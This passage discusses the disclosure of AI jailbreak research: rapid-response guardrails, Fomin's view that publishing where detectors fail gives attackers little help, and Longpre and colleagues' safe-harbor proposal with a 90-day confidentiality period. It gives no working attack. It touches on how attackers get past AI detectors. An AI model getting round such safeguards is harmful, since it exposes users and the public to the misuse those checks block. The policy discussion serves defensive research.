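Publishing attacks can help defenders too, since the rapid-response guardrail learned to block most similar attacks after seeing one example of each technique. Fomin argues that publishing where detectors fail gives attackers little help, because they already get past detectors in practice. This supports publishing test results more than it supports publishing working jailbreaks.

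Longpre and colleagues argue that their safe harbor would not protect malicious users, because researchers would have to show afterward that they had followed the rules. The rules include reporting flaws promptly and keeping the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The delay gives developers time to respond, but some jailbreaks, particularly those that help with weapons, could still be dangerous when it ends. For these, a developer could share the prompts privately with other developers and publish only summary figures.
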